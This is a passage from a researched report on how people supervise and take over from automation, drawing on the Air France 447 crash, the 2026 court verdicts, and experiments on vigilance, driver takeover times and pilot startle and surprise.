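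The 13 events are a weak guide to how often a crew would lose control. The BEA could use only flights for which it had both recordings and crew reports, which excluded any flight whose crew did not survive. The 13 safe outcomes could also be partly luck. If one crew in ten lost control in such an event, there would be about a one in four chance that all 13 would keep control.

### Why the risk seemed to be under control

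Before the crash, Airbus had classed a sudden loss of airspeed readings as "major", the second lowest of four severity levels, on the assumption that pilots were trained in a procedure for dealing with it. Boeing gave the same label to a failure of MCAS.

Airlines reported 16 incidents in cruise to Airbus between February 2005 and March 2009, nine of them in 2008. Airbus concluded each time that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed, and kept the classification. Under the approved rules, it did not have to notify the European regulator, EASA, of incidents in this class. EASA learned of the recent problems only in September 2008, after another airline, Air Caraïbes, wrote to the French authorities about two of its flights. On 30 March 2009, two months before the crash, EASA decided not to make airlines replace the probes.

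Air France had also noticed the pattern. Its captains reported nine incidents in ten months and mentioned a stall warning in seven of the reports. Two captains warned that the failure was so hard to make sense of that it could destabilise a crew. The airline's safety staff checked flight data and interviewed most of the pilots concerned, then decided in autumn 2008 that there was no immediate danger. A notice to pilots that November described the incidents but did not repeat the procedure or specify when to use it.

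The procedure left room for doubt. Airbus told Air France in September 2008 that pilots should carry out the immediate actions from memory only when safety was at risk, and that it was not at risk in cruise. Air France had split the procedure into two parts. A crew who judged the flight safe could go straight to the second part, which had no reminder to switch off the automatic systems. They might therefore leave the misleading flight directors on.

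The BEA found that the authorities had regarded the risk as mitigated because a procedure existed, although crews were not applying it. Nobody had hidden the incidents, but a safe landing looked like proof that the procedure had worked. After the crash, the BEA checked the recordings for the steps in the procedure and found no sign that any of the 13 crews had followed them. The aircraft had survived because of what the pilots did instead, which nobody had trained or tested crews to do reliably.

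In April 2009, Air France decided to replace the probes on all its A330s and A340s. The first new ones arrived on 26 May, six days before the crash, but the aircraft that flew from Rio still had the old type.

### How much to blame the crew

The pilots made serious mistakes. The pilot flying raised the nose when he needed only to level the wings, and he kept raising it during a stall warning that lasted almost a minute. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told him to descend, but did not make sure he did. No one used the airspeed procedure or the stall procedure.

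The BEA's human factors specialists asked whether a different crew would probably have responded the same way. The earlier events suggest that many would have been confused, skipped the procedure and doubted the stall warning. Flight 447's crew were typical in those respects, so replacing them would not have solved the problem. But none of the other crews held the nose up through a long stall warning. Even the TAM pilots, who also began by pulling back hard, pushed forward when they heard the warning.

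According to Lacagnina, the BEA made a similar distinction. It thought startle, an involuntary reaction to a sudden shock, could explain the pilot's excessive first movement of the stick, but not why the pilot kept it up. The flight director, habits learned at low altitude and a belief that the aircraft was going too fast could all have contributed. The recordings cannot show how much each factor mattered, or whether the pilot would have recovered if any one of them had been absent.

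Learmount points out that regulators approve an aircraft on the assumption that its pilots have certain basic skills. Flight 447's crew were fully qualified, so either they were unusual or the qualifications did not guarantee those skills. The training records support the second explanation, at least for stalls at high altitude. The pilots' mistakes caused the stall, but Airbus, Air France and the regulators had relied on a response that few crews had practised. Earlier flights suggested that crews were not responding that way, so an accident was likely after enough such handovers.

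### The French court cases

French prosecutors took both companies to court for involuntary manslaughter. A lower court acquitted them in April 2023, finding some errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Such a link may have been hard to prove because crews on earlier flights had faced the same failure and landed safely. Nobody could be certain that new probes or better training would have changed what this crew did.

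The Paris Court of Appeal overturned the acquittals on 21 May 2026 and convicted both companies. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), it held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash and fined each the maximum of €225,000. Airways (2026) reports that the court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" and said the companies could have prevented it by dealing sooner with known risks such as probe icing and inadequate pilot training.

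The word "solely" goes further than the BEA's findings, which list the pilots' control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall among the causes. Unlike the court, the BEA does not assign blame. A court can accept that pilots made mistakes and still hold the companies responsible for leaving them unprepared. After the Uber crash, by contrast, prosecutors charged the car's operator and not the company.

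Airbus and Air France both said they would appeal again, which could prolong the case for years, Newsday (2026) reported.

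## Experiments on monitoring automation and taking over from it

The Uber, 737 MAX and Air France crashes involved only a few operators, but researchers can put dozens of people through the same failure in an experiment. Some experiments test whether people notice that automation is going wrong. Others, mostly with drivers, measure what happens once a person has to take over.

### Watching for rare signals

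During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that revealed German submarines. According to *Workload Transition*, a book from the US National Academies, the airmen were well trained and motivated, but missed more and more blips as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

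Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory with his Clock Test, a simulated radar display. A pointer moved around a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double step, which the observer had to report. Observers detected fewer double steps as the session continued. Researchers have since found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks that involve watching for occasional signals.

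An observer may miss more signals because they have become worse at telling a signal from background noise, or because they want stronger evidence before reporting one. False alarms help separate these explanations, since an observer who has only become more cautious should raise fewer.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Greenlee and colleagues that applied this reasoning to cars. People spent 40 minutes in a driving simulator and pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard. Those using Level 2 automation, which the driver has to supervise, did about as well overall as those driving by hand, but their performance declined more steeply during the drive. They raised more false alarms and became worse at telling hazardous events from harmless ones, so caution alone cannot explain the decline. Lee and colleagues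 point out, however, that pressing a button is not the same as braking or steering.

### Steady automation and competing tasks

Mackworth's observers watched for signals without a machine's help, whereas a fallback operator usually has to catch what is missed by the automation they are monitoring. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reproduced this arrangement with a simple flight simulation on a personal computer.

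Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on target by hand and managed its fuel while an automated routine monitored its systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to notice the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

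After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues called this the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. A plausible explanation is that people settled into a habit of checking when reliability was constant, while changes in reliability kept reminding the others that they could not depend on the automation.

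The researchers also had people monitor the systems as their only task. Those people detected failures very efficiently, and the reliability of the automation made no difference. This suggests that people with several tasks shifted their attention away from the one the automation seemed to be handling. If steady automation simply made people drowsy or careless, it should also have affected those who had only one task.

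Mackworth's observers, by contrast, got worse even though they too had only one task, possibly because their signal was brief and faint. People may be less likely to miss a signal during a half-hour session if it is easy to recognise once they look at it. The single-task result is also weak evidence of how a bored operator behaves outside a laboratory. Vasquez's job at Uber was mainly to watch the road, yet she spent a third of the trip looking down.

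The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both experts and beginners, and found that simple practice did not overcome it. This may be because complacency is partly a way of dividing attention between tasks, and more practice with a reliable machine gives a person more reason to attend to other tasks.

### Why people miss rare failures

The 1993 experiment compared steady automation with changing automation, so it does not directly show that people miss more failures when failures are rarer. There are still two good reasons to expect this, and neither depends on the operator being lazy.

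How an operator should interpret ambiguous evidence depends on how common faults are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gauge is 20 times as likely to flicker when there is a fault as when there is none. The odds of a fault after a flicker are then the odds beforehand multiplied by 20. If one check in five coincides with a fault, the flicker raises the odds from 1 to 4 to 5 to 1, and the operator should act. If only one check in 1,000 coincides with a fault, the flicker raises the odds from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 50. An operator who ignores flickers in that case will be right about 98% of the time but will miss the fault when one occurs.

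The other reason is how often they look. Suppose a fault can be corrected only in its first 20 seconds. An operator who checks the display every ten seconds will always see it in time, while one who checks once a minute will catch only one fault in three. But frequent checks are worthwhile only if faults are common.

Both effects grow stronger as the machine improves. They also explain why the first failure after a long faultless run is so dangerous. The operator hasn't seen the machine go wrong recently and may mistake the early signs for something harmless.

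### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Designers can also choose how much of a job to automate. A hospital system might point out a patient's abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver a drug through a pump. Researchers say a system has a higher "degree of automation" if it takes over later stages of this sequence or does more within a stage.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues expect that as the degree of automation (DOA) rises, people will do better and have less work while the automation functions, but do worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. An earlier meta-analysis, led by Linda Onnasch in 2014, tested the idea by combining the results of 18 studies.

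The meta-analysis measured how consistently each outcome rose or fell as the degree of automation increased. A score of +1 means the outcome rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step up.

| Outcome | Studies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
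| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

All four results went in the expected direction, but the benefit in routine work was much more consistent than the harm after a failure. Five of the nine studies that measured failures found harm. The results for awareness were even more mixed, and two studies found that it improved.

The trade-off was sharpest when automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. Among the six studies that covered this change, the average score was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This fits Endsley and Kiris's finding that people lose track of the situation when they receive decisions passively. Not all six studies measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 comes from very few experiments.

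These scores show how consistent an effect is, not its size. A hospital cannot use them to judge whether a few bad outcomes after failures would outweigh years of better routine work. Also, most participants were students doing simplified tasks.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed nuclear operators work through realistic procedures in a full simulator of their control room, with different degrees of automation. The operators' awareness of the situation improved as the automation did more. The study found neither the expected drop in workload nor the expected harm when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning warned designers not to apply results from simple tasks to complex work.

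Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their prediction, because the automation had kept working throughout. The automation was a computer system that helped the crews carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, and the failure was a valve that would not close. In a proper test, the computer system would have suggested wrong steps or stopped working. Wickens and colleagues also objected that the awareness test asked operators which readings mattered, not what the readings currently were, and that there were only eight crews in each condition. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

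The first objection is the strongest. An assistant that keeps working may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, even if the same crew would struggle after the assistant went wrong. But the reply does not show that the lumberjack effect occurs in control rooms, and Wickens and colleagues accept that this is still unresolved. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued in an earlier exchange that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should study them directly instead of predicting their behaviour from laboratory tasks.

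Balfe's *Impact of Automation* offers some support for that caution. In a complex control environment, the highest level of automation reduced perceived workload in both normal and disrupted periods, and made performance more consistent across people. But a disruption is not necessarily a failure of the automation, so this result also does little to test the central prediction.

### How quickly drivers take over

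Researchers have measured takeovers far more often in cars than in control rooms. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the interval from a prompt, which could be a request from the car or an event on the road, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button.

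The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. The mean was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, which mostly left drivers eight seconds or less before a collision, and 3.95 seconds where there was little urgency.

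Comparisons within the same experiment are better evidence of what causes a delay, because the drivers, the simulator and the instructions are usually similar.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Looking at a hands-free task, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
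| A request from the car, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |

Zhang and colleagues think takeover time reflects how fast people want to react as well as how fast they can, which would explain the first effect. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before taking over. This may also be why the analysis found no clear effect of age. Older people react more slowly, but they may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they do not have to.

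The difference between holding a device and looking at a fixed one suggests that much of the delay occurs because the driver's hands are occupied. A driver holding a phone has to put it down, or work around it, before gripping the wheel. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive and understand the prompt.

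At 120 km/h a car travels 33.3 metres per second, so in the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds it covers about 91 metres before the driver does anything. If the driver then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs another 79 metres to stop, for a total of about 170 metres.

Suppose instead that the driver was holding a phone and took 1.33 seconds longer. The car would travel another 44 metres before braking began. If a stationary lorry stood 170 metres ahead, the driver without a phone would stop just short of it, and the one holding a phone would hit it at about 90 km/h. The averages come from many different situations, so this is an illustration, not a prediction, but it shows why a short delay can decide whether there is a serious crash.

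Average takeover times are a poor basis for deciding how much warning a car should give, because slower drivers need more time. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer. The slowest drivers, such as those asleep at the wheel, have a disproportionate share of crashes. The published averages also leave out drivers who never responded, so they understate how long drivers take.

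Earlier reviews suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over, and that ten seconds is probably adequate. Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend a safe figure because they could not tell from their data how often drivers would crash. They thought engineers would achieve more by giving drivers extra time, for example with longer-range sensors, than by inventing new kinds of alert.

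### Touching the wheel and being in control

A driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and still not know what is in the next lane. Takeover time covers only the period up to the driver's first intervention, so it does not show whether the driver understood the situation or steered well. Reviewers now treat the speed and quality of a takeover separately. For example, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) examines takeover performance alongside takeover time and the time available.

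Cameras and sensors can time fairly precisely when a driver looks up, grips the wheel and first turns it, but not when the driver understands the situation, which may happen after the driver has started steering.

Very fast takeovers can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers who were short of time or mentally overloaded responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A driver who takes four seconds, checks the mirror and changes lanes smoothly has taken over better than one who swerves after one and a half seconds.

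Poor control can also continue after the takeover. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues report in *Automation Aftereffects* that drivers in simulator studies drove worse, responded later and made more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres after a period of automation, and that longer periods seem to worsen these effects. Nobody yet knows how far this applies on real roads.

How much drivers have to catch up on depends partly on what they were doing beforehand. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), another meta-analysis, found that drivers who did other tasks while using automation were less aware of their surroundings than people driving by hand. This was also true of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front but leaves the steering to the driver. Having to steer gives drivers a reason to look at the road. When the car steers as well, they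 are much freer to turn to something else.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) found that many drivers do not act even when they see a danger and have their hands ready, though much of this research assumes they will. They ran three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 drivers, all employees of Volvo Cars, where the researchers also worked.

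Each driver supervised a car that steered itself and followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The self-steering car drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front swerved, revealing either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane.

In the first experiment, the researchers gave 30 drivers only brief instructions and no reminders to watch the road. Eleven of them looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only six steered away from it. Nobody hit the obstacle because the car stopped by itself, but it was unclear how many drivers would have intervened if the car had not stopped.

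In the other two experiments, the car did not brake. The researchers tried to make the 76 drivers better supervisors by telling them they were responsible for intervening and reminding anyone who looked away for too long. Sixty drivers also had training about a specific danger they might face, an object in the road that the car would not detect. Half of those 60 had to keep their hands on the wheel.

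The reminders made drivers watch the road much more, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still hit the obstacle. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 others. Seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel shortly beforehand. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from holding the wheel, but it clearly did not reliably prevent crashes.

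When the researchers interviewed the drivers who had crashed, most said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle or had realised too late that it would not. One had been about to steer but thought the car would do it. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch. After thirty minutes in which the car drove faultlessly, these drivers believed it could cope, despite what they had heard in training.

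Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used the videos to reconstruct when each driver reacted. The obstacle came into view about 11 seconds before the car would reach it, then disappeared behind the vehicle in front. That vehicle began to swerve with about 3.5 seconds left, and the whole obstacle was visible about a second later. Drivers who crashed were generally later at every step, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never touched the wheel. All of them reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle.

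The experiment is strong evidence that looking is not enough, but attention may still have mattered. In the third experiment, about 38% of the drivers who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had shown low visual attention during the preceding half hour. Some drivers may have stopped watching closely because they trusted the car, so trust could have delayed them in two ways.

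The researchers measured trust only after drivers had encountered the obstacle. A person who has just driven into something may explain their failure to act by saying they trusted the car, which would make the link between trust and crashing look stronger than it was. The experiment also had no comparison group driving the same route by hand, and even an attentive driver might hit an object that appears three seconds ahead, though most drivers in the experiment avoided it.

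A warning could make a large difference here. In another test-track experiment, the car signaled drivers to take over shortly before a hazard came into view. All of them took over, and none hit the hazard. A warning removes doubt about who should act. But a car can give one only if it detects that it has reached its limits, and the car in Victor's experiments had not detected anything wrong.

### Seeing a hazard but reacting late

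The most recent evidence supports this distinction between seeing and acting. Lee and colleagues put 48 people in a moving-base simulator at the University of Leeds, where each completed four drives through a town at 30 mph (48 km/h). They drove by hand in two of the drives and supervised a Level 2 system with their hands off the wheel in the other two. Eye-tracking glasses recorded when they first looked at pedestrians and oncoming cars that might get in their way.

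Drivers generally looked at these hazards equally early with and without automation. In one of the six types of event, where a pedestrian approached from the left but stopped at the kerb, they looked about half a second earlier with the automation on. But when a pedestrian stepped out from the left or an oncoming car turned across their path, drivers using automation braked or steered about one second later than when driving by hand. A car at 30 mph travels 13 metres in that time. For a pedestrian from the right, the delay was about 0.6 seconds.

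People driving by hand often responded before a danger had fully developed, for example by slowing down as a pedestrian walked towards the road, in case the person stepped out. With automation on, they were more likely to wait and see, and less likely to respond at all to pedestrians who then stopped at the kerb.

An expectation mismatch cannot easily explain this delay, because the researchers had told drivers that the system could not detect any hazards. Their instruction to keep the automation on as much as possible may explain part of it, since braking or steering would have turned it off. If the pedestrian stops, someone driving by hand has lost nothing by easing off the accelerator, but someone who took over from the automation has to switch it back on. Drivers of real Level 2 cars face a similar choice, but no researcher is asking them to keep the system on.

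Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers with their hands on the wheel reacted faster to silent failures, where the system gives no warning. This seems to conflict with Victor's result, but the type of failure may explain the difference. A driver holding the wheel might feel the car steering wrongly but would not feel an obstacle in the road ahead.

Studies of how people behave while supervising a car are less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, note that some earlier experiments found that drivers looked away from the road much more with partial automation, but others did not. Results on mental workload are also mixed. However, Lee's results show that a driver who is watching the road may still react later than one who is steering, so a study that measures only where people look could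 miss a loss of safety.

### How far laboratory results apply

Drivers probably respond faster in experiments than they would on the road, because experiments often make them take over repeatedly. In Zhang's analysis, people responded about a second faster on their second takeover, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition. Lee's drivers met a possible hazard roughly once a minute, while a commuter whose car has worked for a year has had no such practice.

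Researchers would find it very hard to recreate the commuter's situation. If a system fails once in every 1,000 hours of driving, they would need about 50,000 hours to observe 50 failures. They would also have to let people use the car for months before the first failure. Victor's experiments came closer than most, with only one or two problems in each drive, but even half an hour without a problem is a short time to form a habit.

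Some volunteers will pay more attention than they would alone because they know researchers are watching, while others may feel protected. On the Swedish track, two researchers rode in the car, one as a backup driver, and some participants said that hitting the obstacle probably would not have been dangerous. People may also respond with less urgency in a simulator, where nobody can be hurt. Nearly all the studies in Zhang's analysis used simulators, and only five used real cars.

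For these reasons, the direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to real roads than its exact size. A handheld phone will probably delay a takeover on a motorway too, but not necessarily by 1.33 seconds. Estimating how often ordinary drivers fail to intervene requires records of normal driving, so the 28% who crashed on the test track can't serve as that estimate. Expectations are a particular problem in studies of pilots, because airline crews go into a simulator knowing that something is about to go wrong.

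## Simulator experiments on startle and surprise in pilots

Since the loss of Air France 447, regulators have asked airlines to prepare crews for startle and surprise. These reactions have different causes and may need different remedies, although people often treat them as one. Researchers have therefore tried to find out how much each impairs a pilot.

### Two different reactions

Startle is a brief, involuntary reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a gunshot. According to *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit* (Landman, 2019), it begins within 10 to 20 milliseconds. The eyes blink, muscles in the face and neck tighten, and the person stops what they were doing and looks for the source. The reaction fades if the source is harmless, but if it looks dangerous, the heart keeps racing and stress may build.

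The startle reflex is short, but it can disrupt a person's work for longer. Landman cites experiments by Thackray in which pilots were worse at a tracking task for at least 30 seconds after a startling stimulus. *Pathological Reactions* (Martin, Murray and Bates, 2013) treats 30 seconds as the upper limit of the disruption. Startle is stronger in someone who is already afraid.

Surprise is the mismatch between what a person expected and what is happening. It is slower than startle and lasts until the person can explain the event. Lightning in a thunderstorm can startle a pilot who expects it, and an autopilot can cause surprise alone by quietly starting a turn nobody asked for.

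### How a pilot finds a new explanation

In 2017, Landman and colleagues published a model of what happens to a pilot in an unexpected event. It centres on the "frame", the knowledge a person uses to make sense of a situation. A pilot whose frame is "normal approach" knows what the instruments should show, which sounds matter and what to do next. The pilot looks, interprets what they see, acts, and checks the result against the frame.

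A pilot may not notice a small mismatch. A large one causes surprise, and the pilot may decide that they misread the instrument, or keep the frame and add a detail to it. If neither works, they have to replace the frame, which Landman calls reframing. People tend to put this off because it takes effort. Until they find a new frame, they can't tell which information matters, so they react to one thing after another.

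Stress makes reframing harder. It draws attention to whatever is loudest or most alarming and away from what the pilot meant to check. People under stress also find it harder to switch between tasks or see how separate facts fit together, and they prefer simple, familiar solutions. Pilots can experience this stress when they are startled or when they realize they don't understand what the aircraft is doing.

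Landman applies the model to West Caribbean Airways Flight 708, which crashed in 2005. The crew had turned on the anti-icing systems at an altitude too high for the engines to maintain performance. The aircraft slowed and stalled, and the stall disturbed the airflow into the engines, which lost more power. The captain took this for an engine failure and raised the nose, although the first officer twice said they were stalling. The crew asked air traffic control for a lower altitude but did not declare an emergency, so they seem to have underestimated the danger at first. Landman therefore thinks the captain settled on the wrong explanation without being badly startled.

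If the model is right, the same pilot should handle the same failure worse when expecting something else.

### The same stall, expected and unexpected

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested 20 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 7,000 flying hours each. After a briefing on stall recovery, the pilots practised recovering from eight unusual situations, including four stalls, in a moving simulator. Each pilot then faced one further stall twice, once expecting it and once not, in an order that varied between pilots.

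A tailwind caused the stall by cutting the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator trimmed the nose up without the pilot noticing. In the expected version, pilots knew they would stall when they reached a landmark. In the unexpected version, they believed the stall exercises were over and a test of disorientation had begun. The tailwind struck as they looked down to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles.

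The researchers checked whether pilots followed four parts of the recovery procedure.

| What the pilot had to do | Pilots who did so, expected stall | Pilots who did so, unexpected stall |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic thrust early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose before correcting a roll | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower it promptly and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

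Fourteen pilots met fewer of these standards in the unexpected stall than in the expected one, and none met more. They still recovered safely, losing an average of 1,693 feet, compared with 1,508 feet when they knew the stall was coming.

On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots rated their surprise at 1.4 in the expected stall and 8.4 in the unexpected one. Their startle ratings rose less, from 1.2 to 4.3. Their anxiety did not differ reliably between the two stalls, and their heart rate went up by about 14 beats a minute in both. One pilot said that he "had to think for a moment and regain control". Surprise therefore seems able to disrupt a procedure that a pilot practised within the hour, even when it adds little fear.

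In an earlier FAA experiment, reported in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues used a similar trick. They told 45 airline pilots to expect a familiarisation flight to Washington's Reagan National Airport and an abandoned landing at 480 feet. At 2,100 feet, with the autopilot on, a tailwind built up to 74 knots in five seconds and stalled the aircraft. All the pilots agreed that this surprised them. Fewer than a quarter strictly followed the recovery procedure from their briefing, and fewer than half kept the nose down until the stall warning stopped.

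These pilots did not also face a stall they had been warned about, so nobody can tell how many would have made the same mistakes without the surprise. The procedure was also new, and some pilots may have returned to the older habit of adding thrust to save height. The later experiment is better evidence because each pilot served as their own comparison.

### A loud noise just before a decision

Martin and colleagues studied startle by frightening pilots at a moment when the correct action was already clear. Eighteen pilots flew two approaches in an airliner simulator. On an approach in cloud, pilots descend to a set height and must climb away, or "go around", if they cannot see the runway from there. The cloud extended to 100 feet below the set height, so every pilot would have to go around. On one of the approaches, a fire alarm and the sound of an explosion went off when the aircraft was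 40 feet above the set height, about three or four seconds away at a normal rate of descent.

Five pilots flew the startling approach normally, and six were slightly late. Martin and colleagues judged that the other seven did very badly, because they either went around at once or reacted after a long delay. Three pilots descended to less than 100 feet above the ground, and two of them set off a warning to pull up. Two pilots landed from severely unstable approaches.

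The total of seven includes some mistakes that were much more serious than others. A pilot who went around at the sound of the explosion acted on impulse, but would have had to go around a few seconds later anyway because of the weather. It was far more dangerous to keep descending towards a runway the pilot could not see.

In the journal paper on the experiment, *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots* (2016), Martin and colleagues argue that startle does more harm when a person already feels threatened, because it adds to stress that the continuing danger sustains. That fits an approach in low cloud, but a fire alarm also conveys information. A pilot who hesitated may reasonably have been wondering whether the aircraft was on fire and whether it would be safer to land, so a meaningless bang would have been a purer test of startle.

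### Delays, wrong actions and failures to diagnose

The experiments provide more evidence about pilots acting late or doing the wrong thing than about pilots misunderstanding the problem.

In Landman's stall experiment, the average time before pilots did anything rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds when the stall was unexpected. The researchers warn that part of this increase probably came from distraction, since the pilots were looking at the sickness scale, so surprise alone may not have doubled the delay. Pilots also get distracted in real cockpits, and several told the researchers that this distraction was realistic.

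The distraction explains the wrong actions less convincingly. One pilot who had met all four standards in the expected stall pushed the nose down fully in the unexpected one, but turned the controls fully against a roll at the same time. Pilots naturally want to level the wings, but they have to lower the nose first. Landman, Groen and colleagues write in *Keep Calm and Reframe* that even a minor surprise can lead pilots to respond by reflex instead of analysing the situation.

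A false expectation can also cause a wrong action without any shock. In two other experiments, one in a simulator and one in an aircraft, Landman led non-pilots to believe they were banking one way when they were banking another. She then asked them to level the wings using the artificial horizon, the instrument that shows the bank. Some misread it and rolled the wrong way. They did so too quickly for startle or surprise to have overwhelmed them first, so Landman attributes the error to what they expected to see. Some took a long time to correct it.

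The stall and the interrupted approach did little to test pilots' ability to diagnose a problem. A stall warning identifies the problem, and Landman's pilots reported only slightly more confusion when the stall was unexpected.

In 2013, Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams came closer to testing how well pilots diagnose a problem. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that they gave 18 Boeing 747 pilots emergencies in a simulator. Every pilot responded correctly when the emergencies matched the versions from training, but the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar forms. Landman notes that in one of these emergencies, a sudden change in wind, pilots had trouble recognising the problem as well as responding to it.

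Casner's pilots knew the correct responses because they had just carried them out, but they were less able to recognize when a response applied if the signs looked different. Geven argued that people have to learn to recognize this, and that ordinary drills don't teach it because pilots are told the problem in advance.

### What startle does to spare attention

The most recent experiment found an effect of startle but none of surprise. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 professional pilots fly eight short scenarios in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft. Two scenarios were uneventful, and the others included an engine failure, a lightning strike, a main display that went blank, and cargo that slid noisily towards the tail and pitched the nose up.

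While flying, the pilots listened to a series of numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. People answer more slowly when their minds are busy, so the delay indicated how much attention the pilots had to spare. After each scenario, the pilots rated how startled and how surprised they were on scales from 1 to 5.

Pilots answered about 0.05 seconds more slowly for each extra point on the startle scale, so a pilot at the top of the scale would be about 0.2 seconds slower than one at the bottom. Startle did not reliably affect how many answers they got right. Surprise had no separate effect on speed or accuracy.

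Having to control the aircraft mattered at least as much as startle. After the researchers allowed for startle, pilots still answered about 0.26 seconds more slowly during the engine failure than during a normal takeoff. The effects of the lightning and the blank display faded quickly, but when pilots had to struggle to control the aircraft, their answers stayed slow for the whole 28 seconds of the test. Some of what looks like lingering startle in an emergency may therefore come from the effort of flying a damaged aircraft.

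These results are compatible with the stall experiment, because Chen and colleagues measured spare attention and the earlier study measured whether pilots followed a procedure. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the pilots needed little thought to deal with the surprise because the events were easy to explain. The more surprising scenarios did tend to slow answers more, but eight scenarios are too few to separate the effect of surprise from that of other differences between them.

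The evidence on startle is also mixed. Chen and colleagues contrast their result with a recent laboratory experiment in which startle did not impair people doing a single mental task, and slightly improved their performance when the task was hard. They think people can compensate for a startle when they have no other task and feel no threat.

### Why a takeover from automation is so surprising

A takeover in automated flight is likely to surprise a pilot because it follows a quiet period, happens rarely, and differs from earlier ones. Landman suggests that making sense of a strange event is particularly hard after a long automated stretch, because it takes active thought and the pilot is not mentally prepared for it. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a 2022 review for the FAA, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues expect such events to become rarer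 and less alike as automation improves.

The automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it, as it did before the Boeing 747-SP's dive. In 2013 a Boeing 737 approaching Brisbane began to climb unexpectedly because the crew had earlier selected an autopilot mode by mistake. They noticed quickly and disconnected the autopilot. But it had been keeping the wings level despite a slightly off-centre rudder, and without it the aircraft later began to bank left. The crew assumed that the autopilot was causing the problem again, and took 80 seconds to realise that it was off. They probably thought of this explanation first because it had been right a few minutes earlier.

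Finally, several alerts may arrive together, as they did for the 737 MAX and Air France crews. *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* (2024) notes that conflicting or ambiguous cues make it harder for pilots to revise their understanding of the situation. Even if each alert is correct, the pilot has to find the one cause that explains them all, while stress makes it harder to connect separate facts.

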